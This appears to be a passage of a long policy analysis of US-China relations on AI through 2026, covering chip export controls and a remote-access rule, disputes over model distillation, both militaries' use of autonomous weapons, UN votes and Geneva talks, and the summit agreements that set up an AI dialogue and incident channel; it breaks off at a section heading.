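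When Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, exporters were unsure whether they could now sell to Chinese-owned firms in places such as Malaysia. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement of November 2023 had never lapsed.

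Chinese companies could still rent the chips through cloud services, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called a "path of least resistance" around the controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS regulate such access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

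### The rule that took effect during the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, BIS filed a rule that limits this renting. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of processing performance at one site or across linked sites.

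The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with nearly the same raw speed, so 760 is a little over a third of that cluster. A Chinese firm that stays below the threshold can still run a business on rented chips but would struggle to train a leading model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are excluded. Indonesia had helped found the Chinese-led AI organisation four months earlier. BIS notes that the rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

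Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Chinese firms may still rent capacity in American data centres and use foreign ones for content recommendation systems. The first exception makes more sense if Washington mainly wants to keep the chips where it can cut off access than if it aims to deny China compute altogether.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before such meetings, and the Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department helped write new limits on Chinese AI while he was leading the AI talks with China.

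China's Foreign Ministry said that the rule went against the two sides' consensus and promised "necessary measures", Stan reported. It also accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The ministry may have been referring to an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce. Stan described a bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology limits and Beijing keeps critical minerals flowing. American officials had already complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain first. Ng reported that the written truce runs until 10 January 2027.

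### How far the controls hold China back

Chinese developers have complained more about chips than about money. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been funding. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with two leading Chinese companies. It reports that Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. It also reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed a November date for GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, and that the new rule could delay the model into 2027.

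These sources are anonymous, and the effects they attribute to the November rule are forecasts. American companies' separate efforts to stop rivals from copying their models partly caused the delay that had already happened. Z.AI also found a partial workaround with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times as large.

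Earlier controls had similar results. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* found that American officials had underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. They had also relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were meant to allow.

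The evidence suggests that the controls delay Chinese models and make them more expensive but do not stop them. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because Washington has loosened them so often. The Institute for Security and Technology expected the H200 sales to improve China's ability to build frontier models, and the November rule then removed part of that benefit by limiting rentals. According to Stan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that the rentals the rule targets would make up nearly a third of China's advanced compute.

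### The dispute over copied models

A developer can also catch up by learning from a rival's model. In distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions, record its answers and train their own model to reproduce them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors from using their models this way.

In a White House memo in spring 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* listed the memo among several moves by China hawks in the administration to undercut the case for closer ties before Trump's trip to Beijing in May.

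On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency made the accusation more detailed in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the agencies alleged that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They described fraudulent accounts and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models.

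The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, which they said excluded the value of the copied data. DeepSeek had said in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research.

China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Beijing can argue that distillation is common and that an answer to a paid question is not obviously stolen property, but this is a weaker defence against the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Distillation is also hard to police. Martindale noted that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, and the House committees found that American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models.

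The delay at Z.AI suggests that copying matters, because better safeguards would not have held up a company that didn't depend on copying. It does not show that copying is the "core" of Chinese AI. DeepSeek has published original methods for training models cheaply, and nobody can distil the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that summer forced a year of unsettled American policy debate into a single news cycle.

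The dispute directly affects safety talks. An outside tester checks a model for dangerous abilities by sending it thousands of difficult questions and recording the answers, and someone trying to copy the model does the same. An American company that suspects Chinese laboratories of theft will therefore be reluctant to give Chinese testers access to its models. A Chinese company may suspect that an American request for details of its training is a search for evidence of copying.

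### Leverage or containment

Some supporters of export controls see them as a bargaining tool. Roytburg reported that loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in Washington in September 2026. The United States could offer a set number of chips in return for a commitment it could check, such as testing Chinese models for dangerous cyber abilities before release. Because developers need newer chips every few years, Washington could stop later deliveries if China broke its word, a stronger response than it has to most broken promises on AI.

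So far Washington has traded relief from chip export controls for things other than AI safety commitments. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from those sales. The conditions of the January 2026 rule protect American supply and screen out unauthorised users, but none concerns how Chinese developers test the models they train. China also has leverage from its minerals. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in order to promote domestic chips, so Beijing may not concede as much for access to American chips as its complaints suggest.

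The opposing argument is that controls persuade Beijing that safety talk is a form of containment. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad took effect on 17 November 2023, two days after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The December 2024 package came 16 days after the Lima meeting. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* described one of the package's aims as choking off China's access to the future of AI. The November 2026 rule brings to three the number of summits with new limits close to them. Some of this timing was coincidental, since Washington had announced the 2023 rule a month earlier, but Chinese officials have little reason to assume so.

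Other governments share the suspicion. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interpreted this as a criticism of the chip controls. Rhodium Group's *All In* had described Washington's gamble in 2023 as the assumption that it could tighten controls on an insecure China and manage the consequences with diplomatic guardrails.

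That gamble has partly worked. China endorsed human control of nuclear weapons at Lima two years after the first controls, and it agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 with most of those controls still in force. It also went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington announced the new rule. The containment argument therefore cannot explain whether Beijing talks, though it is better at explaining which topics Beijing will discuss. Chinese officials have accepted principles and lines of communication, which do not restrict their developers, and have resisted proposals to limit what models can do. The leverage argument remains untested because Washington has not publicly offered chips in exchange for a safety commitment.

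### How close the models are

The leading models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Americans often assume the gap is about six months. The House committees wrote in November 2026 that this assumption no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example was Z.AI's newest open-weight model. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

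Five months is not much less than six, so the example is weaker evidence of a shrinking gap than the committees suggest. It also compares only one skill, and American companies may have stronger models that they have not shown. But it does show how briefly withholding a model can delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Within half a year of the American developer restricting access, anyone could download something comparable. The committees add that users can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Z.AI, the company that made the downloadable model, was already on the American export blacklist.

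The size of the gap affects the leader's interest in restraint differently from the follower's. In the stag hunt described earlier, holding back was the better choice only if a government thought the chance that the other would also hold back was above two-thirds. If a long American lead meant that China could not overtake during a pause for testing, holding back alone might be worth 1 to the United States instead of 0. Holding back would then be worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that China also holds back, against *p* + 2 for pressing ahead, and the required chance would fall to one-half.

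China is worse off in the same situation, because mutual restraint would keep it in second place. If that reduces the value of mutual restraint to China from 4 to 3.2, China should hold back only if 3.2*p* is more than *p* + 2, which means it would have to be about 91% sure of American restraint. A large gap therefore makes it easier for Washington to slow down but harder for Beijing to agree to do the same. An equal deal is fairer when the gap is small, but each government then fears that it will lose the lead if it alone delays, even briefly.

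With a lead of about half a year, an American company can spend several extra weeks testing a model before release and still be ahead. But withholding a dangerous capability for a year is unlikely to keep it out of circulation unless Chinese developers withhold it too. The US government therefore has a stronger interest in Chinese restraint than it had when China was further behind, though many in Congress conclude instead that tighter controls are needed to widen the gap again.

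Beijing has its own reasons to be careful with open weights, since criminals can use a downloaded model against Chinese banks as easily as against foreign ones. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which the committees saw as a way to exploit customers who had come to depend on them. The restriction would also meet some of the requests an American safety negotiator might make.

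## What both militaries did, and how both states voted, 2024 to 2026

Export controls limit what Chinese developers can build, but not how either military uses the AI it already has. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have both kept adding AI to combat units since the Lima meeting. Biden and Xi promised prudence there but set no criteria for it. However, each government has explained elsewhere what it thinks caution requires, and its conduct can be judged against that explanation.

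### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The American standard is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgement, but not a person's approval of each shot. An officer may decide where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, and leave the weapon to choose the individual targets.

Senior officials must review such a weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman review it again before units receive it. The developers must show that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They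 must also test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, protect it from tampering and prepare training for its operators. Lawyers check it against the laws of war. If engineers change the software later, they must test it again.

Many weapons do not need the senior review. These include missiles that home in on a target chosen by a person, supervised guns that defend a ship against a sudden salvo of missiles, and jammers and other systems that disable equipment without physical force. The review is therefore aimed at weapons that search for targets, especially those that could kill people.

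The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons that have passed or failed review. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2025, it must report to Congress every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congressional committees, but not the Chinese government, can use these reports to check whether officials follow the directive.

The procedure also depends on people who can run demanding tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent operational testing office to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed weapons delivery. The armed services still test their own systems, but Congress created the independent office in the 1980s because the services also want to field the systems they test.

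### Faster adoption under Hegseth

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, lets combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a board that can waive internal requirements, including some on testing, if no statute imposes them. Hegseth asked officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

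The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09. But the directive is a departmental rule rather than a statute, so Pentagon leaders can change it or grant exceptions without a vote in Congress.

On 30 September 2026, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands are headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

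In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets out the command's mission and timetable. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to make the enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation doesn't come.

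Setting up a new command does not prove recklessness, since "unmanned" includes drones that a pilot flies by remote control, and one headquarters could apply the same tests and training to everyone. Ambitious timetables are also poor evidence of what troops will have. An earlier programme, Replicator, was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years of its launch in 2023, but reportedly delivered only hundreds. However, the mission statement that Vincent quotes concerns speed, scale and cost, and does not mention human judgement.

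The Pentagon also refused to let a supplier limit how it used AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and held that a contractor should not decide military policy. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting that a company's ability to influence its models could be a security risk.

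The dispute shows that the government will not accept a second, outside check, so the caution in American practice depends on officials who are under orders to move faster and on a testing office half its former size. It does not show that the Pentagon plans to put Claude in charge of a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would apply if it did.

### What China means by intelligentised warfare

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave armies tanks and aircraft, informatisation linked them through networks, and intelligentisation (*zhinenghua*) uses AI to help run the whole force. Xi called for faster intelligentisation at the Communist Party's 2017 congress, and a 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

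PLA writers imagine battles in which software merges reports from satellites, ships and drones, finds the weak points in the enemy's network, and proposes a plan before the enemy's staff understands the situation. Swarms of cheap machines then carry out much of the attack. The aim is to break the links between the enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons rather than destroy every unit. Many of these writers expect people to move from approving individual actions to setting goals and supervising. This is a large change in what "human control" means, although China uses the same phrase throughout its public statements.

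Party leaders who insist on commanding the PLA from the top have reason to distrust weapons that act on their own. But if they also doubt the skill or loyalty of their officers, they may prefer software that does what headquarters programmed.

### Notices, parades and journals

The best public evidence on what the PLA buys comes from its procurement notices. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 66,000 records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis tools were prominent among them. The team estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon. A later study from the same centre found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 to more than 1,500 companies, universities and institutes. In 2025 Reuters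 found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek.

These records prove broad demand but contain little about safety. A notice describes what a unit wanted to buy, and researchers cannot tell from it whether the product worked or who must approve its use. The most sensitive programmes do not appear in the records. Corruption cases in the PLA's equipment branches are another reason not to accept a supplier's description without checking it.

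At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed large uncrewed submarines, jet drones built to fly alongside fighters, and four-legged robots. The display gave no information about their software, and a vehicle on a parade truck may be a prototype or a mock-up. In January 2026, state television reported that a single soldier could supervise a swarm of more than 200 drones. If that is accurate, the soldier cannot be judging each target separately.

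Chinese specialists write openly about the dangers of military AI. Sam Bresnick, also at the Georgetown centre, reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles on the subject in a 2024 study. The writers worried that the PLA had too little combat data to train systems, that an enemy could jam or deceive its sensors and networks, and that weak testing would leave commanders unsure when to trust a machine. Some feared that AI would misread a situation and escalate it. In July 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and called for legal and ethical research.

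Such articles are written mostly by researchers rather than commanders, and a warning about poor data can also be a way to ask for funding. Still, the concerns closely match what American reviewers must check under Directive 3000.09. An American negotiator who raised testing or deception would be raising problems that the PLA's own experts have described.

China has not published a counterpart to the directive. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China calls for human control and asks states not to seek absolute military superiority through AI, but the paper sets out no Chinese procedure for approving a weapon and names no office that could refuse one. The PLA publishes few of its regulations, so such a procedure may exist in secret.

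There is therefore more public evidence about the United States than about China. Outsiders know about the cuts to the American testing office, the strategy's tolerance for risk and the dispute with Anthropic because American officials publish, leak and go to court. A Chinese company that refused a PLA request would have no comparable way to make the dispute public, so the absence of known Chinese lapses is not a sign of greater caution. The record does establish that both militaries are expanding their use of AI, that the United States has a written safeguard but fewer people applying it, and that China has not shown other countries the safeguard it asks them to trust.

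### Declarations and summits

The two countries' diplomacy on military AI began at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, where both were among about 60 governments that endorsed a "call to action" on responsible military AI. In this very general political commitment, the governments accepted that humans should remain responsible and accountable.

At the same summit the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which it revised and reissued that November. Nearly 60 states have joined it, but China has not. The declaration extends much of Directive 3000.09 to other militaries. Its members promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, tests across a system's life, and training for personnel to guard against automation bias. They also promise safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended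 ways. The first version included human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. American officials dropped that clause from the final text, which made it easier for other states to join but removed the subject Biden and Xi later agreed on.

China sent a delegation to the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the "blueprint for action" that the United States endorsed. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while rivals did not.

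### How the two countries voted

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, took military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*). The resulting resolution was the Assembly's first on the subject (UNODA, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*). It covers all military AI, from logistics to weapons, and both the United States and China voted for it (UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, 2024).

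A separate series of resolutions concerns only autonomous weapons. The December 2024 resolution created a new UN forum to discuss them, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The United States voted for it and China abstained (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024).

A year later the Assembly took up both subjects again. It asked states to complete the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations", and it arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The United States opposed both texts, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China abstained on autonomous weapons. The UN lists only the opponents and abstainers for the military AI vote, and China is in neither group, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

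| Text | Date | Yes–no–abstain, or support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action | February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | Nearly 60 states so far | Author | Not joined |
| Seoul blueprint | September 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Assembly: autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained |
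| Assembly: military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes |
| Assembly: autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained |
| Assembly: military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| A Coruña text | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |

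Biden's diplomats cast both American votes in December 2024, within weeks of the Lima meeting, and Trump's diplomats later reversed the American position on both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the new American explanation that the military AI resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The United States was objecting to what the resolution might lead to, since the resolution itself provided only for three days of talks in 2026 and a summary by the UN's disarmament office.

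China's votes varied more by subject. It supported the Assembly's general text on military AI in 2024, but abstained in both votes on the specific weapons that the text's principles would affect most. It also abstained on nuclear command in 2025.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to get a mandate for one at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Any one of the convention's 128 parties could block the mandate, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) explains.

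In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the draft text changed over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Treaty supporters then gave way step by step, and the "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

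The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and governments have two years to draft it. They had not started drafting rules in the previous 13 years of discussion. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and any party, including the United States and Russia, can veto the outcome.

Løvold wants a treaty and blames Russia and the United States for the lack of one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as these two countries. By Løvold's account, both governments gradually weakened the text earlier in the week, and Russia objected most stubbornly in the final hours. Neither report presents China as having weakened the text. That fits China's habit of abstaining, and it had little need to resist publicly while others did.

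According to Bessent, Trump and Xi had agreed on the principle of human involvement that same week. Trump's government was nevertheless unwilling to let 128 countries turn that principle into law.

### China's five criteria

China can support a ban on autonomous weapons in principle because it defines them so narrowly. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of such weapons, and in 2022 it used them to describe an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Most analysts interpret this to mean that a weapon has to meet all five.

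The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, clearly meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody approves the target after launch. Its crew programs a search area and launches it. The drone then circles until it detects an enemy radar, dives at it and explodes.

| China's criterion | Does the Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Carries enough force to kill | Yes, it has an explosive warhead |
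| No human intervention or control during the entire task | Partly. People choose the area and launch it, then play no part |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Arguably. The original version has no link for recalling it, though it destroys itself if it finds no target |
| Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only radar signals that it recognises |
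| Learns by itself and develops beyond what people expect | No, it works from a stored list of signals |

The Harpy clearly does not meet two of the criteria, so it does not count as an unacceptable weapon. A treaty with this definition would ban almost nothing that an army plans to buy. Even a more advanced drone that learned during combat and attacked people without any approval would fall outside the category if engineers added a working off switch. A weapon that attacked regardless of its target would already break the laws of war, and commanders have little use for a machine that may attack their own troops.

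China's 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. The original Harpy does not seem to qualify, because its crew cannot recall it. But it is not "unacceptable" under the paper's definition either, and China has not explained what rules should apply to weapons in between.

Chinese diplomats argue that states should first agree on what to ban, then move to a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. A narrow ban could be a start because it would establish that some degree of autonomy is illegal. But China said in 2018 that its proposed ban covered use and not development, and its definition excludes China's own drones and swarms. The proposal requires Beijing to give up very little and lets it appear more willing than Washington to accept a treaty.

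### Why Washington prefers standards that do not bind

American diplomats have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons under presidents of both parties. They argue that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, whatever their technology. They add that the technology changes too fast for any definition to last, and that autonomous weapons may spare civilians if they identify targets better than frightened soldiers do. They prefer the term "human judgment" to "human control", because an operator can have full control of a badly aimed weapon and still kill the wrong people. In Geneva the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

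Nonbinding standards have advantages over a treaty. The Political Declaration went from draft to launch in nine months, while the Geneva process took more than a decade to reach a drafting mandate. An army can adopt such standards at once and revise them after an accident. A treaty would add little assurance between rivals if neither could check the other's software.

A later government can abandon a nonbinding standard as quickly as an earlier one adopted it, as the reversal of the American votes between 2024 and 2025 shows. A preference for nonbinding texts also no longer fully explains American policy, because the Trump administration turned down the Assembly's resolutions and the A Coruña text, all of which were nonbinding. The administration now objects to multilateral oversight itself, although it may accept similar wording directly from Beijing.

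### Where the positions overlap

The United States and China agree on more than their votes suggest, including on some positions that other parties oppose. Both regard many highly autonomous weapons as legitimate and reject the broad ban that campaigners want. Both prefer to discuss the subject in Geneva, where each has a veto. They accepted the September text on autonomous weapons and the November mandate there.

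Both states also accept that the laws of war apply to AI and that people remain responsible for what it does. Both endorsed the Hague text in 2023 and voted for the Assembly's military AI resolution in 2024. On weapons, their most specific point of agreement is that someone should be able to stop a system that goes wrong. China lists this among the features of an acceptable weapon, the American declaration calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate, and Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or request instructions if it can't finish its task as intended.

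A joint rule on stopping a weapon would cover far more systems than China's definition does, and it would not require the United States to accept a treaty. Negotiators would still have to decide whether a timer that ends the mission is enough or whether an operator must be able to intervene throughout. Directive 3000.09 allows a timer, but China's description of an acceptable weapon requires that an operator be able to intervene. That requirement would seriously constrain drones that have to fly through jamming, including China's own.

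## What the 2026 summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen agreed on AI

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Washington in September, their governments put in writing a dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. Reports from Shenzhen two months later added "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, but these reports were based on what Trump and Bessent told American broadcasters. The two leaders announced no joint rule on stopping weapons that go wrong.

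### Beijing, 13 to 15 May

Analysts at Fudan University noted that Trump's trip to Beijing was the first visit by an American president in nine years. Days before he left, American officials told reporters they would raise concerns about AI but gave no specifics, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). On Air Force One after the meeting, Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The two governments had no agreed list of guardrails, so he could have meant anything from testing new models to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima.

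Chinese accounts were more definite about procedure than Trump's, which named a subject but no format. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's CISS, describes constructive exchanges on AI and an agreement to launch a dialogue between the governments, but does not specify what the dialogue would cover.

Two days after the summit, the White House summarized the results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). Its title refers to deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and it opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". TNW, a technology news site, pointed out that the signed AI text observers had been waiting for never arrived. It read Trump's remarks on the plane as a "procedural signal" rather than a policy announcement.

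That seems right, but the signal did lead to a meeting. According to the Washington Examiner, officials were planning by July to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, and expected to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions from competition over them. The first exchange came about four months after the Beijing summit, compared with six months between Biden and Xi's summit in Woodside and their officials' talks in Geneva.

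### New York, 20 September

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI during a weekend of trade talks. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and compared AI to other cross-border activity in which governments benefit from more transparency (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Xinhua's account of the talks mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no details.

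Sedensky also quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thought it significant that both sides had agreed to continue. Chen described the notification mechanism, which was then only an American proposal, as an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy.

The same weekend, the two sides agreed to set up a Board of Trade to negotiate lower tariffs on "nonsensitive" goods. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said these could include farm products, energy and medical devices. Advanced chips are presumably too sensitive for the board. Chinese officials with complaints about export controls would therefore have to raise them elsewhere in the trade consultations, and the AI talks are an obvious place. American participants in the 2024 Geneva talks recalled that the conversation soon turned to export controls.

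### Washington, 23 to 25 September

The presidents' meeting turned the American proposal into a written agreement within days. The White House published its version, the *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit, late on 25 September. About seven hours later, China published the English version of its list of eight "deliverables and understandings", which has the AI dialogue as its seventh item.

The wording below comes from the American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and from the list by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

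| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", still to be established | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

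Apart from the name, the two passages are so similar that the delegations must have negotiated them together. This is an improvement on the Beijing summit in May, when each side described something different. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments count New York as the first.

The delegations also replaced the notification mechanism Bessent had proposed with a communication channel. A notification mechanism implies that a government must tell the other side about an incident, while a channel only lets it do so. The final text therefore requires less of each government, but it covers more events because it omits his limit to incidents that could affect national security. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Neither government has said who asked for the change. Beijing had more reason to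 want a looser text, since it had been wary of earlier American proposals on AI, but American agencies may also have been reluctant to promise warnings about their own companies' failures.

In May, the White House described the new relationship as one of "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", another small change that suggests China's negotiators were paying attention to wording.

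Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents. He pointed to its emphasis on regular work by officials, military dialogue and crisis management, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). For AI, this was still mostly an intention. In their passages on the dialogue, the governments did not specify who would lead it, how often it would meet after November or what it should produce.

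### "Super intelligence" or AI

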